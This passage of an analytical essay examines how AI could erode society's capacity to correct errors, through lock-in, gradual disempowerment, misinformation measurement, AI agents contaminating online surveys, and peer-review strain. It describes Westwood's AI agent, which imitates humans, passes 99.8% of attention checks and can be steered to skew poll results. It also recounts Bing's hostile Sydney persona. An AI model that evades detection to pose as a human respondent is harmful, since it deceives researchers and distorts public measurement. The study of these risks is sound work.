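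A small change in how well a society responds matters more when crises recur. Suppose that one grave crisis occurs every decade and that the society has a 5% chance of failing to handle each. The chance of at least one failure in 50 years is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

If the chance of failing each crisis is 20%, the result is

1 − 0.80^5 ≈ 67%

If the required level keeps rising, the chance of failure might instead climb from 5% in the first decade to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% in the next four. The chance of at least one failure over the five decades is then about 56%, even though the risk in the first decade is the same as in the first calculation.

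Not every failed response ends in mass death. If one failure in ten did, the 23% and 67% would fall to about 2.5% and 10%. Crises are not independent, because people learn from them. After South Korea handled an outbreak of MERS badly in 2015, it changed its rules so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly. When Covid arrived, it was testing widely within weeks. But a failed response can also leave a society less able to handle the next crisis, if officials lose the public trust they will need.

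The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the required level rising faster than society's abilities, and nobody has measured either. Covid is mixed evidence. Parts of the public rejected good advice, but scientists had vaccines ready within a year, and Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that these prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year of use. The best test would be to compare how well countries handle similar crises over several decades, allowing for their wealth and technology. If they did no worse as the crises became faster and more complex, Seger's worry would be much less convincing.

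### A build-up of smaller failures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two ways AI could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a single event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh likens this to climate change, where each emission does little harm but the total can do irreversible damage. The stock-and-flow model of uncorrected errors behaves similarly when its checkers become overloaded, because it recovers only from shocks up to a certain size.

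Her illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the years before the collapse, deepfakes and personalised propaganda make reasonable public debate almost impossible. People lose their shared ways of verifying documents and recordings, and they can't rely on private conversations either, because fake messages can imitate their friends and relatives.

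Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to help restore order, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly fought with AI weapons.

In Kasirzadeh's story, fakes and distrust make the blackout much harder to recover from, though they do not cause it. This is plausible, since recovery depends on people believing instructions about where to find water or when to stay at home. It is less clear how much difference distrust would make. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, engineers restored nearly all of it within a day and most people stayed calm, though that was a far smaller shock than the one Kasirzadeh describes.

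Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and gives the example of Covid, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, partly because those connections also carried vaccines and money. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe is not evidence for the next, and point out that people live in many different places and may be able to adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

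The step from worldwide disorder to permanent collapse is therefore the weakest in the scenario. To support it, researchers would have to identify something that survivors could not rebuild and explain why. To test the less extreme claim that accumulated distrust makes disasters deadlier, they could compare how quickly high-trust and low-trust regions recover from similar blackouts or floods. If trust made little difference, there would be little reason to keep the epistemic part of the scenario, though the cyberattack would still be dangerous.

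### Losing control without a collapse

A society could also lose the ability to steer itself while its economy grew and basic services kept working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Even a dictator needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits funded the state, and AI ran the police, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public.

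The main epistemic link in this argument is that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that destroys the community holding it tends to disappear too, which has roughly limited how harmful beliefs can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on ideas themselves. They could also try variations faster than people develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as most people's learned suspicion of spam.

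Their early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these posts and articles entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in an unrelated model, Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, and it was mostly spread by people, so the example shows that an idea can persist in AI models, but not that it can do so without human help.

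People might also fail to notice their loss of influence if AI supplied most of their news and analysis. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that they would stay so passive. He objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules for AI. He also expects countries with different laws and politics to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

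This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but it doesn't rule out a bad ending. Jedlička himself thinks events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He also warns against survivorship bias: societies have often corrected themselves in time, but that doesn't guarantee they will when they face AI systems more intelligent than people.

Resistance also depends on people knowing what to resist. The textile workers could see the machines, but someone whose benefits an AI system has cut may not know that thousands of others have the same complaint unless a court or a reporter finds out. Damage to courts and newspapers could therefore weaken the resistance that Jedlička expects. A formal right to object may not help. *Policy myopia* describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution appears to take objections seriously and uses the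 credibility it gains to hand more decisions to AI.

The least certain step is that governments would stop responding to citizens once they no longer needed their work. Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, because they too can raise money without taxing wages. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to keep autocrats in power, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The argument would be much weaker if democracies that came to rely on taxing AI profits still changed policy when voters objected, and stronger if they began to ignore election results or stopped publishing information that voters needed.

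### How a shared error could become permanent

People may stop correcting a shared error if they learn from AI models that have learned from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs comes to dominate and persists while the alternatives fade or disappear. In the paper's mathematical model, many people estimate an unknown quantity, such as the length of a bridge. Each person keeps taking measurements and tells an AI model what they believe. The AI model combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone.

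A user double counts her own opinion when she treats the model's answer as independent confirmation, because the answer already includes that opinion. She becomes more confident than she should be, and the model then learns from her confidence and passes it on. As this repeats, old opinions can gain so much weight that new measurements hardly matter.

Whether this happens depends on the number of users, *n*, the weight *a* that the model gives to each user's belief, and the weight *b* that each user gives to the model's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. Lock-in occurs when

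*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 users, weights of 0.1 on both sides give a value of 1. At or below 1, everyone eventually finds the right answer, but above 1 the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer and become very sure of it. A chatbot with millions of users doesn't automatically exceed 1, because the model may give each person a much smaller weight.

"Wrong" here also means only that the answer is not exactly right. With 100 users and weights of 0.2, the group would typically miss the true length by less than a tenth of the usual error in a single measurement, because the users' early errors largely cancel out. The danger is much greater when the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction, as first reports about a new virus might. Those errors would not cancel out, and better evidence would get little weight when it arrived later.

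Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with a language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Copies of the model played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debate forum, and another copy played an authority that read and summarised all their opinions. After the group had consulted the authority repeatedly, opinion on every topic had moved close to one extreme. The simulated people received no new facts, so the experiment can't show whether evidence would have changed their minds. Real people may also be more stubborn than language models playing them.

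Qiu and colleagues took their real data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Over time, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

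Qiu and colleagues rightly call this early evidence. Users may have changed what they used the chatbot for, and writing about fewer subjects doesn't necessarily mean they adopted anyone else's opinions, let alone false ones. No one has proven that people in such a loop would resist good new evidence. Researchers could test this by giving some people a model that keeps learning from their answers and others one that doesn't, and later showing both groups clear evidence against their beliefs. If both groups changed their minds equally often, lock-in would look unlikely.

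Some influences also work against lock-in. People check facts for themselves, and developers can train models on problems whose answers don't depend on popular opinion, such as mathematical proofs. These influences are weakest for moral and political questions, which no outside test can settle.

### Societies that lived with falsehood

A broader objection is that societies have managed for centuries with widespread false beliefs and heavy censorship. The Soviet Union banned books, falsified history and backed Lysenko's false biology, yet it put the first satellite into orbit and lasted for almost 70 years. Its leaders protected some of the knowledge they needed. In 1949 officials cancelled a campaign against modern physics, reportedly after Igor Kurchatov, the head of the atomic bomb project, warned that the bomb could not be built without that physics.

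This record is good evidence that a society doesn't collapse as soon as many of its members believe false things. It is weaker evidence against the risk of mass death. In 1958 Chinese officials, under pressure to show success, claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. The real harvest was about 200 million. The state took grain from villages on the basis of inflated figures and went on exporting it. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million.

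The disaster required officials who were afraid to report the truth and a leader who punished the man who did, but it did not require a public that believed falsehoods, since the starving villagers knew there was no grain. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because reporters and opposition parties force the government to act. This famine is therefore among the strongest historical evidence for the correction view. But Mao's government crippled correction by force, which is different from the slow loss of skill and money that AI might cause. The Chinese state also survived and changed its policy in the early 1960s, so even this failure was not permanent.

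AI might help to prevent such disasters. Researchers already use it to estimate harvests from satellite images, which would make a false figure of that size hard to sustain today. If earlier warnings and better advice cut the chance of mishandling each grave crisis from 20% to 10%, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would drop from 67% to 41%. To encourage such uses, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that anyone reviewing the safety of an AI system should ask whether it makes the institution that uses it better or worse at correcting errors.

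But Peng had warned Mao, who could have responded to a satellite estimate the same way he responded to Peng. AI can help people detect errors without making those in power willing to correct them. The relevant evidence is whether governments admit and fix serious mistakes that AI has exposed, even when doing so embarrasses them.

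## How false belief in a population is measured

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers have to infer beliefs from what people read, say and do. In public debate, people often confuse four quantities: how much false content exists, how many people see it, how many believe it, and how many act on it.

How many fake articles exist, how many people read them, how many believe them and how many act on them can change independently. Suppose AI raises the number of fake articles about a vaccine from 1,000 to a million, but still only 50,000 people read one, 500 of them believe it and 20 skip the vaccine. The harm is the same as before, even though there are 1,000 times as many fake articles.

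| Quantity | Usual measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| False content that exists | Fact-checkers judge a sample of posts or articles | Anyone can collect public posts, but only the platforms can draw a full random sample |
| People who see it | View counts, or panels of people who let a company track their viewing | Platforms and audience-research companies |
| People who believe it | Surveys | Pollsters and universities |
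| People who act on it | Records of vaccinations, turnout or payments | Health services, election offices and banks |

Actions are the best evidence of harm, but records of them are incomplete. Election offices may know who voted but not how, so nobody can look up whether a false story changed a vote. Pollsters sometimes ask people about their own behaviour instead. In a YouGov poll commissioned by Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, 80% of adults were concerned about political misinformation, and 27% of those said it had affected how likely they were to vote. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and some may have been put off voting by the worry itself rather than by any false claim.

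### How much false content people see

The best-known low estimate of exposure to fake news predates chatbots. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) used panels that tracked Americans' television viewing and internet use from 2016 to 2018. The average adult spent 460 minutes a day on media. At most 14.2% of that time went to news, and 0.15%, or about 41 seconds, went to fake news.

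"Fake news" here meant time spent on any of 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as deceptive, low-quality or extremely partisan. This definition includes accurate articles on those sites but leaves out false claims on the evening news or in Facebook posts without links. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this omission and add that fake news could still have a large effect on some groups.

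A recent European audit produced much higher figures. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers judged posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They drew 500 posts per platform and country, and a post with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. They then calculated

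prevalence = misleading posts ÷ (misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)

where "unverifiable" posts are mostly opinions. The result was 25% on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. When the team also counted abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without stating a falsehood, TikTok's figure rose to 43% and Facebook's to 34%.

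The 0.15% and the 25% can both be right because they are shares of different things. Allen and colleagues measured a share of all media use, including football and sitcoms. Science Feedback's team searched for posts on five subjects that attract falsehoods, such as health and migration, and half of its search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation ("climate scam", for instance). If 2% of what people watched on TikTok concerned those subjects, misleading posts about them would make up 0.5% of viewing.

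The audit also found AI-made pictures or video in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-made items carried a visible label. About 25% of TikTok posts on the five subjects were misleading, so about 6% were misleading and contained AI-made pictures or video (0.24 × 0.25). The earlier figure of about 1% covered only content that users or platforms had flagged as misleading. Even the audit's higher figures leave out AI-written text, which fact-checkers can't reliably recognise.

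The share of misleading posts on TikTok had risen from about 20% to 25% since the spring of 2025, but the first audit didn't count AI content, so it can't show whether AI caused the rise. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for random samples of posts, which could help answer such questions. It cited their duties under European law, but only LinkedIn supplied the samples.

Collections of striking cases can't replace such samples. For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, researchers analysed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged 84% to be substantially misleading and 41% to have real potential for a specific harm, such as a scam or a riot. These figures describe only the chosen items and don't measure how common such items are. Full Fact also suspected AI involvement in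 four of its published fact-checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, but these counts don't measure prevalence either, because its staff choose which claims to write about.

### True stories that mislead

During the pandemic the *Chicago Tribune* reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a Covid vaccination and that health officials were investigating. The report was true, but a single death is very weak evidence that a vaccine is dangerous. When millions of people are vaccinated, some will die within two weeks by coincidence.

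Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how vaccine content changed people's willingness to get vaccinated. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links, and multiplied each link's predicted effect by its views on Facebook to estimate its overall impact.

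Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but few people saw them. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, the *Tribune* story alone reached more than 50 million users and got over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the overall impact of flagged falsehoods. On that estimate, tracking only flagged falsehoods would miss about 98% of the effect.

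The calculation is limited because it concerns people's intentions, and many who say they won't get vaccinated later do. Multiplying by views also assumes that a tenth worrying story has as much effect as the first. Not every such story is misinformation. Newspapers have good reason to report a death under investigation, because if the vaccine had been dangerous, the public might have learned of it from this kind of story.

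Still, the result fits what fact-checkers see. Full Fact finds that misleading use of genuine information is more common than invention. In April 2026 it found charts or graphics in more than 50 English local election leaflets, and at least 14 made claims about local voting without reliable evidence or were otherwise misleading. Several had bars that were out of proportion to the numbers. AI can produce this kind of material too, and a detector that looks for fabricated pictures would miss it.

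### Errors in surveys

Surveys are the only practical way to measure what a whole population believes, but a wrong answer doesn't always reveal a false belief, because some people have never thought about the question and guess. *Measuring Misperceptions* finds that people who say they are certain of a correct answer hold firm beliefs, but warns against assuming that a wrong answer reflects one. In the KFF poll on vaccine myths, for example, counting everyone who answered "probably true" could make believers look far more common.

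Some people give survey answers they don't believe to show support for their party. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of his crowd and Barack Obama's and asked which had more people. About 15% of Trump voters chose the visibly emptier picture. Few of them can have misread it, so most were presumably expressing support for Trump. But Adam Berinsky tested for such insincere answers in surveys about political rumours and found few, so researchers shouldn't dismiss every partisan answer as insincere.

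Question wording also affects estimates, because people are more inclined to answer "agree" than "disagree", whatever the statement. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes experiments by Hill and Roberts (2023), who gave randomly chosen respondents opposite versions of the same question and found that this tendency inflates estimates of conspiracy belief. Surveys can also underestimate false belief, since some people hide beliefs they find embarrassing.

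Careless answers do the most damage when the belief is rare. Suppose that 2% of people truly believe a claim, and that 4% of respondents answer carelessly, half of them "yes". The share who say "yes" is then

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 50% = 1.92% + 2% ≈ 3.9%

Careless answers can greatly inflate survey estimates of rare beliefs. Suppose 2% of people believe a claim, and 4% of respondents answer yes or no at random. The survey would show 3.9% believing it, nearly double the true figure, and about half of those apparent believers would be careless respondents. If 40% of people believed the claim, the same carelessness would raise the result only to 40.4%. Careless answers can also create a false trend. If the careless share rose to 8% the following year and true belief stayed at 2%, the result would rise from 3.9% to 5.8%.

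Insincere answers can inflate survey estimates of false belief. In a New Zealand study described in Future of Good's *Conspiracy theories*, 6.5% of respondents endorsed the claim that governments are hiding a link between 5G phone networks and the coronavirus. The figure fell to 2.7% after the researchers removed people who showed signs of answering insincerely.

Adding an absurd claim to a survey's list of claims is an easy way to find respondents who agree with claims they don't believe. Researchers can also reverse the wording for half of the sample, or ask the same people again a month later, since people are less likely to repeat a guess than a belief.

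### Finding out what AI caused

Suppose careful surveys show belief in a false vaccine claim rising from 10% to 14% in two years, while chatbot use doubles. AI may have caused the rise, but so may a popular podcast, a politician who began repeating the claim, or a real scandal at a drug company. The national trend would look the same in every case, so researchers also need to know how beliefs would have changed among similar people with less exposure to AI.

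Random assignment is the most reliable way to measure AI's effect on beliefs. The persuasion trials used it, but they mostly tested a single conversation. Longer experiments are possible if a company cooperates. Before the 2020 American election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues worked with Meta to randomise which of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users would deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of political knowledge, though it may have slightly reduced belief in false stories. Researchers could similarly pay randomly chosen people to give up chatbots for several months, but this would miss effects that reach them through friends and newspapers that still use AI.

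A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show whether their beliefs changed before or after they started using a chatbot. That makes it better than a single comparison of users with non-users, but something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a person who has just fallen ill might start asking a chatbot about medicine and also lose faith in doctors for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

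In a natural experiment, an outside event changes exposure for some people and not for others, as hills did for radio reception in Rwanda. Italy's data-protection authority provided one in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Suppose that during a longer ban, belief in the vaccine claim rose from 10% to 13% in the country without the chatbot and from 10% to 14% in a similar country that kept it. The estimated effect of the chatbot would be

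(14 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 1 percentage point

Someone who looked only at the second country would have blamed AI for all four points. The estimate assumes that belief would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both countries, which researchers can partly check by comparing the two countries in earlier years. A four-week ban is probably too short to change many beliefs, and people can get around it.

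### Private conversations with chatbots

Outsiders can search public posts, but they can't draw a random sample of what chatbots tell people in private, because the companies that run the chatbots hold those records. Science Feedback's audit covers posts on social media, so it would not include a false answer that a chatbot gave to a million people in separate conversations.

As a partial substitute, researchers can put test questions to a chatbot, as the audits of election answers did, but this doesn't show how many people ask those questions or how they word them. Researchers can also study conversations that users agreed to share, such as the WildChat collection, but people who share their chats may differ from those who don't, particularly on embarrassing subjects. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap for scams, fraud and other criminal uses of AI-generated content, where individual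 harms are well documented but systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

There are good reasons to keep chatbot conversations private, since people ask about their illnesses and marriages. But a company could count how often its chatbot endorsed each of 100 well-known falsehoods in a month and publish the totals without releasing any conversation. It could also let an independent auditor check the method on a small sample. Full Fact wants the British government to use existing data law to give independent researchers secure access to platforms' data. Extending that access to chatbots would help fill what is probably the largest gap in measuring exposure.

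### AI agents that answer surveys

AI can also corrupt the surveys that researchers would use to detect its effects. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words to build a program that completes online surveys by itself. The program answered as an invented person with a given age, income and education, stored its earlier answers, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. When answering as an 88-year-old mother, it reported spending no time at children's sports because her children were grown.

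The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Some surveys also set tasks that are easy for AI and hard for most people, such as reciting the American constitution, but the program usually declined them. Adding one sentence to its instructions, telling it never to answer negatively about China, cut the share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival from 86% to 12%. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign.

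Estimates of rare beliefs are just as easy to distort. If 30 people in a survey of 1,500 believe a claim, the true figure is 2%. Adding 30 AI respondents who all say "yes" would raise the estimate to 3.9%, the same error that careless answers produced above.

AI agents that answer surveys only to collect the fee might make false beliefs look less common than they are. Westwood's program never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon, and it did not endorse some antisocial statements. If a tenth of respondents were agents that rejected every conspiracy theory, a theory believed by 10% of people would appear to be believed by 9%. Such agents could therefore hide a real rise in false belief.

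The share of online survey responses written by AI is disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an April 2026 study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Prolific, which recruits survey participants, paid for the study and supplied the detector. Westwood objected that outsiders could not test the detector and that Prolific had a financial stake in the result.

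In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) criticize Westwood for withholding the program's code and argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months on a platform that checks documents, devices and past answers. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is fair. It is less reassuring for researchers who post an open link. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey whose researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

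The most careful estimate so far of how often AI agents answer online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to various AI agents, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. One checks for typing that is too fast or too even. Another uses an instruction in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who did so ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly higher than in person, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. On Qualtrics it was 20%.

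Some of those who failed were probably people who pasted in a chatbot's answer, so these figures may overstate the number of independent agents. But a pasted answer can be just as misleading as an agent's when measuring beliefs. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses.

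The five tests caught every fully automated agent whose designer didn't know about them. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests passed them every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and participants earned $1. That loss would deter someone who answers surveys for money, but not a government that wants to change a poll, since 30 such responses would cost about $187. The agents would also need accounts that the platform accepts and selects.

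Researchers need to keep changing their tests for AI-generated survey responses. Analysing the text alone is a weak defence. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors performed closer to chance when agents played a consistent person, though some agents could still be detected from their behaviour across a whole survey. Simple measures help with less determined cheats. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends telling participants clearly not to use AI, asking whether they did, and recording keystrokes. In its tests, agents often disclosed that they were AI.

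The safest method is to choose people at random by address or telephone number. Westwood thinks this is probably immune to fake respondents because they can't volunteer. It costs more than an online survey, but researchers could use it once a year to check online surveys that ask the same questions. If belief in a claim rose in the online surveys but not among people chosen at random, fake or careless respondents would be a more likely explanation than a real change in belief.

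## Early signs that an institution is losing its ability to correct errors

Surveys can show that a false belief is spreading, but not whether journals and courts still catch mistakes. The number of corrections they issue doesn't show this either, because an institution that stops looking for errors reports fewer of them. Suppose a journal publishes 1,000 errors a year and corrects 400. If it corrects only 200 the next year, it may have published half as many errors, or it may have published 1,000 again and caught half as many.

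Springer Nature's *Research Integrity* reports that the publisher, one of the largest in science, retracted 2,923 papers in 2024 and 1,462 in 2025, while submissions rose from 2.3 million to 3.1 million. The publisher may be running out of old fraud to clean up, but its retractions of recent papers also fell, by 44%. It accepted about 17% of submissions, down from 21%, which could mean stricter screening or worse manuscripts. David (2026), in *Scientific Reports 2025*, doubts that a crackdown on fraud at the publisher's biggest journal has worked. RetractBASE's *2025 insights* reports that retraction notices across the whole literature fell by 18.5% in 2025, and suggests that mass retractions in 2024 and slow databases explain some of the drop.

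A publisher's retraction record can look worst just after someone starts checking. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) reports the highest rate, 320 retractions per 10,000 papers, at Hindawi, whose new owner had investigated it for paper-mill output. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, had no recorded retractions before 2020 in a catalogue that goes back to 1997. Nearly all its retractions since then came in one quarter of 2021, after a single incident. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", so the years without retractions are little evidence of the quality of its papers. The recent fall in known cases of invented court citations is similarly ambiguous, because it could reflect either fewer inventions or less detection.

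Retractions also come too late to be a *leading indicator*, a measurement that worsens before an institution fails. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found a median of about two years between publication and retraction, and excluded papers published after 2021 because their retraction record was still incomplete.

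### A queue close to its limit

Delay can give an earlier warning. Suppose a journal can check 100 manuscripts a month. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a manuscript's arrival to the end of its check, in months, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals a month | Average time to finish a check | Time to clear 20 extra manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 1 month |
| 90 | 3 days | 2 months |
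| 95 | 6 days | 4 months |
| 99 | 1 month | 20 months |

Manuscripts pile up even though the journal can handle them all, because they arrive unevenly and editors can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. When arrivals rise from 95 to 99, the journal has 4% more work, but manuscripts take five times as long to get through. The journal still checks every manuscript and its yearly total goes up, so a count of finished checks would not reveal the delay.

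The formula assumes that manuscripts arrive independently at random, that checking times vary randomly around a fixed average, and that one team takes manuscripts from one queue. It also gives long-run averages. If the queue started empty and 99 manuscripts arrived each month, the average delay after a year would still be only about ten days. Real journals have many referees working at once, and conference deadlines bunch submissions together. These differences change the figures, but delay still climbs steeply as submissions approach the number that can be checked.

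Editors can nearly eliminate the delay by checking less. If they spend half as long on each manuscript, capacity doubles to 200, and with 99 arrivals the average time falls from a month to about seven hours. A short delay is therefore a good sign only if checkers still find as large a share of the errors.

### Refusals and rejections

Journals have many more manuscripts to check. Dahl (2026), who runs the submission system ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that journals using it received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the smallest journals received 81% more. Editors have responded by turning down more manuscripts without sending them to referees. They issued 1.69 of these "desk rejections" for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025.

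*Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026), published by the journal *Cyberpsychology*, reports that submissions rose by 55% to 780 in 2025, while the number sent to referees rose by only 8%, to 100. In the first half of 2026, the journal received 507 submissions and its editors rejected 91% without sending them to referees, which left about 46 for review. The number of papers going to referees has therefore stayed about the same while submissions have risen sharply. This may be sensible, but it means that editors now make most of the decisions by themselves, and measuring refereeing times would not reveal the change.

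Referees are also harder to find. They accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne and published the underlying report, says editors now need an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review. But invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the number accepted probably stayed level or rose slightly, and the falling rate partly reflects editors asking more people. The report concludes that peer review is strained but still working.

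An editor could improve this figure by inviting only acquaintances, since Silverchair finds that referees are most likely to accept an invitation when they already know the editor. But acquaintances might be less willing to criticise, so the figure could improve while the reviews get weaker.

### Errors planted on purpose

The most direct way to measure whether checking works is to plant errors and count how many the checkers find. Because the researchers know how many errors there are, they won't mistake a checker's failure to find errors for an absence of errors.

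*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a later, larger trial than the *BMJ*'s first experiment, with 607 of the journal's referees. Every referee was sent three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. On average, referees found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training courses made little difference.

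Those averages probably understate what referees noticed. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, a referee in the *BMJ*'s eight-error test recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. Any one of those flaws was enough to reject the paper, so a good test should record each referee's verdict as well as the number of errors found.

Most of the tests from 2026 have been of AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system's review raised the possibility that some were left out.

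In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Even a system that looks up the cited papers caught only 46.7% of the false citations in astrophysics. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested other models on papers in which one finding, result or conclusion had been changed, and the best system caught 27% of the changes. An author therefore learns very little from a journal's statement that it uses AI review unless the journal also names the system and reports its test results.

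These percentages can't be compared directly with the *BMJ*'s because the errors were different. Litvak threw out his first set of errors because the models found nearly all of them, and a harder set would have lowered every score. A checker can also raise its score by objecting to everything. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the rest were right. Zubeldia and colleagues did test unaltered copies, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

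No published trial seems to have repeated the *BMJ* experiments on human referees since chatbots became common. If referees used to catch 30% of planted errors and now catch 25%, a study would need about 1,250 chances to catch an error in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With nine errors in each paper, that takes only about 140 reports per period, or somewhat more because a careful referee tends to find several errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) also varies the authors' supposed prestige, which would be worth trying with human referees.

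Submitting an entirely fake paper is a cruder test of whether a journal catches errors. Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream* describes how, in November 2025, a journal accepted a nonsense paper about pregnant women craving prime numbers, and pressed for payment. The case exposes one dubious journal, but it is not evidence about journals that do check submissions.

Courts could test their clerks by putting invented citations in practice files, though they can't plant false evidence in a real trial. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage.

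### Errors that everyone could know about

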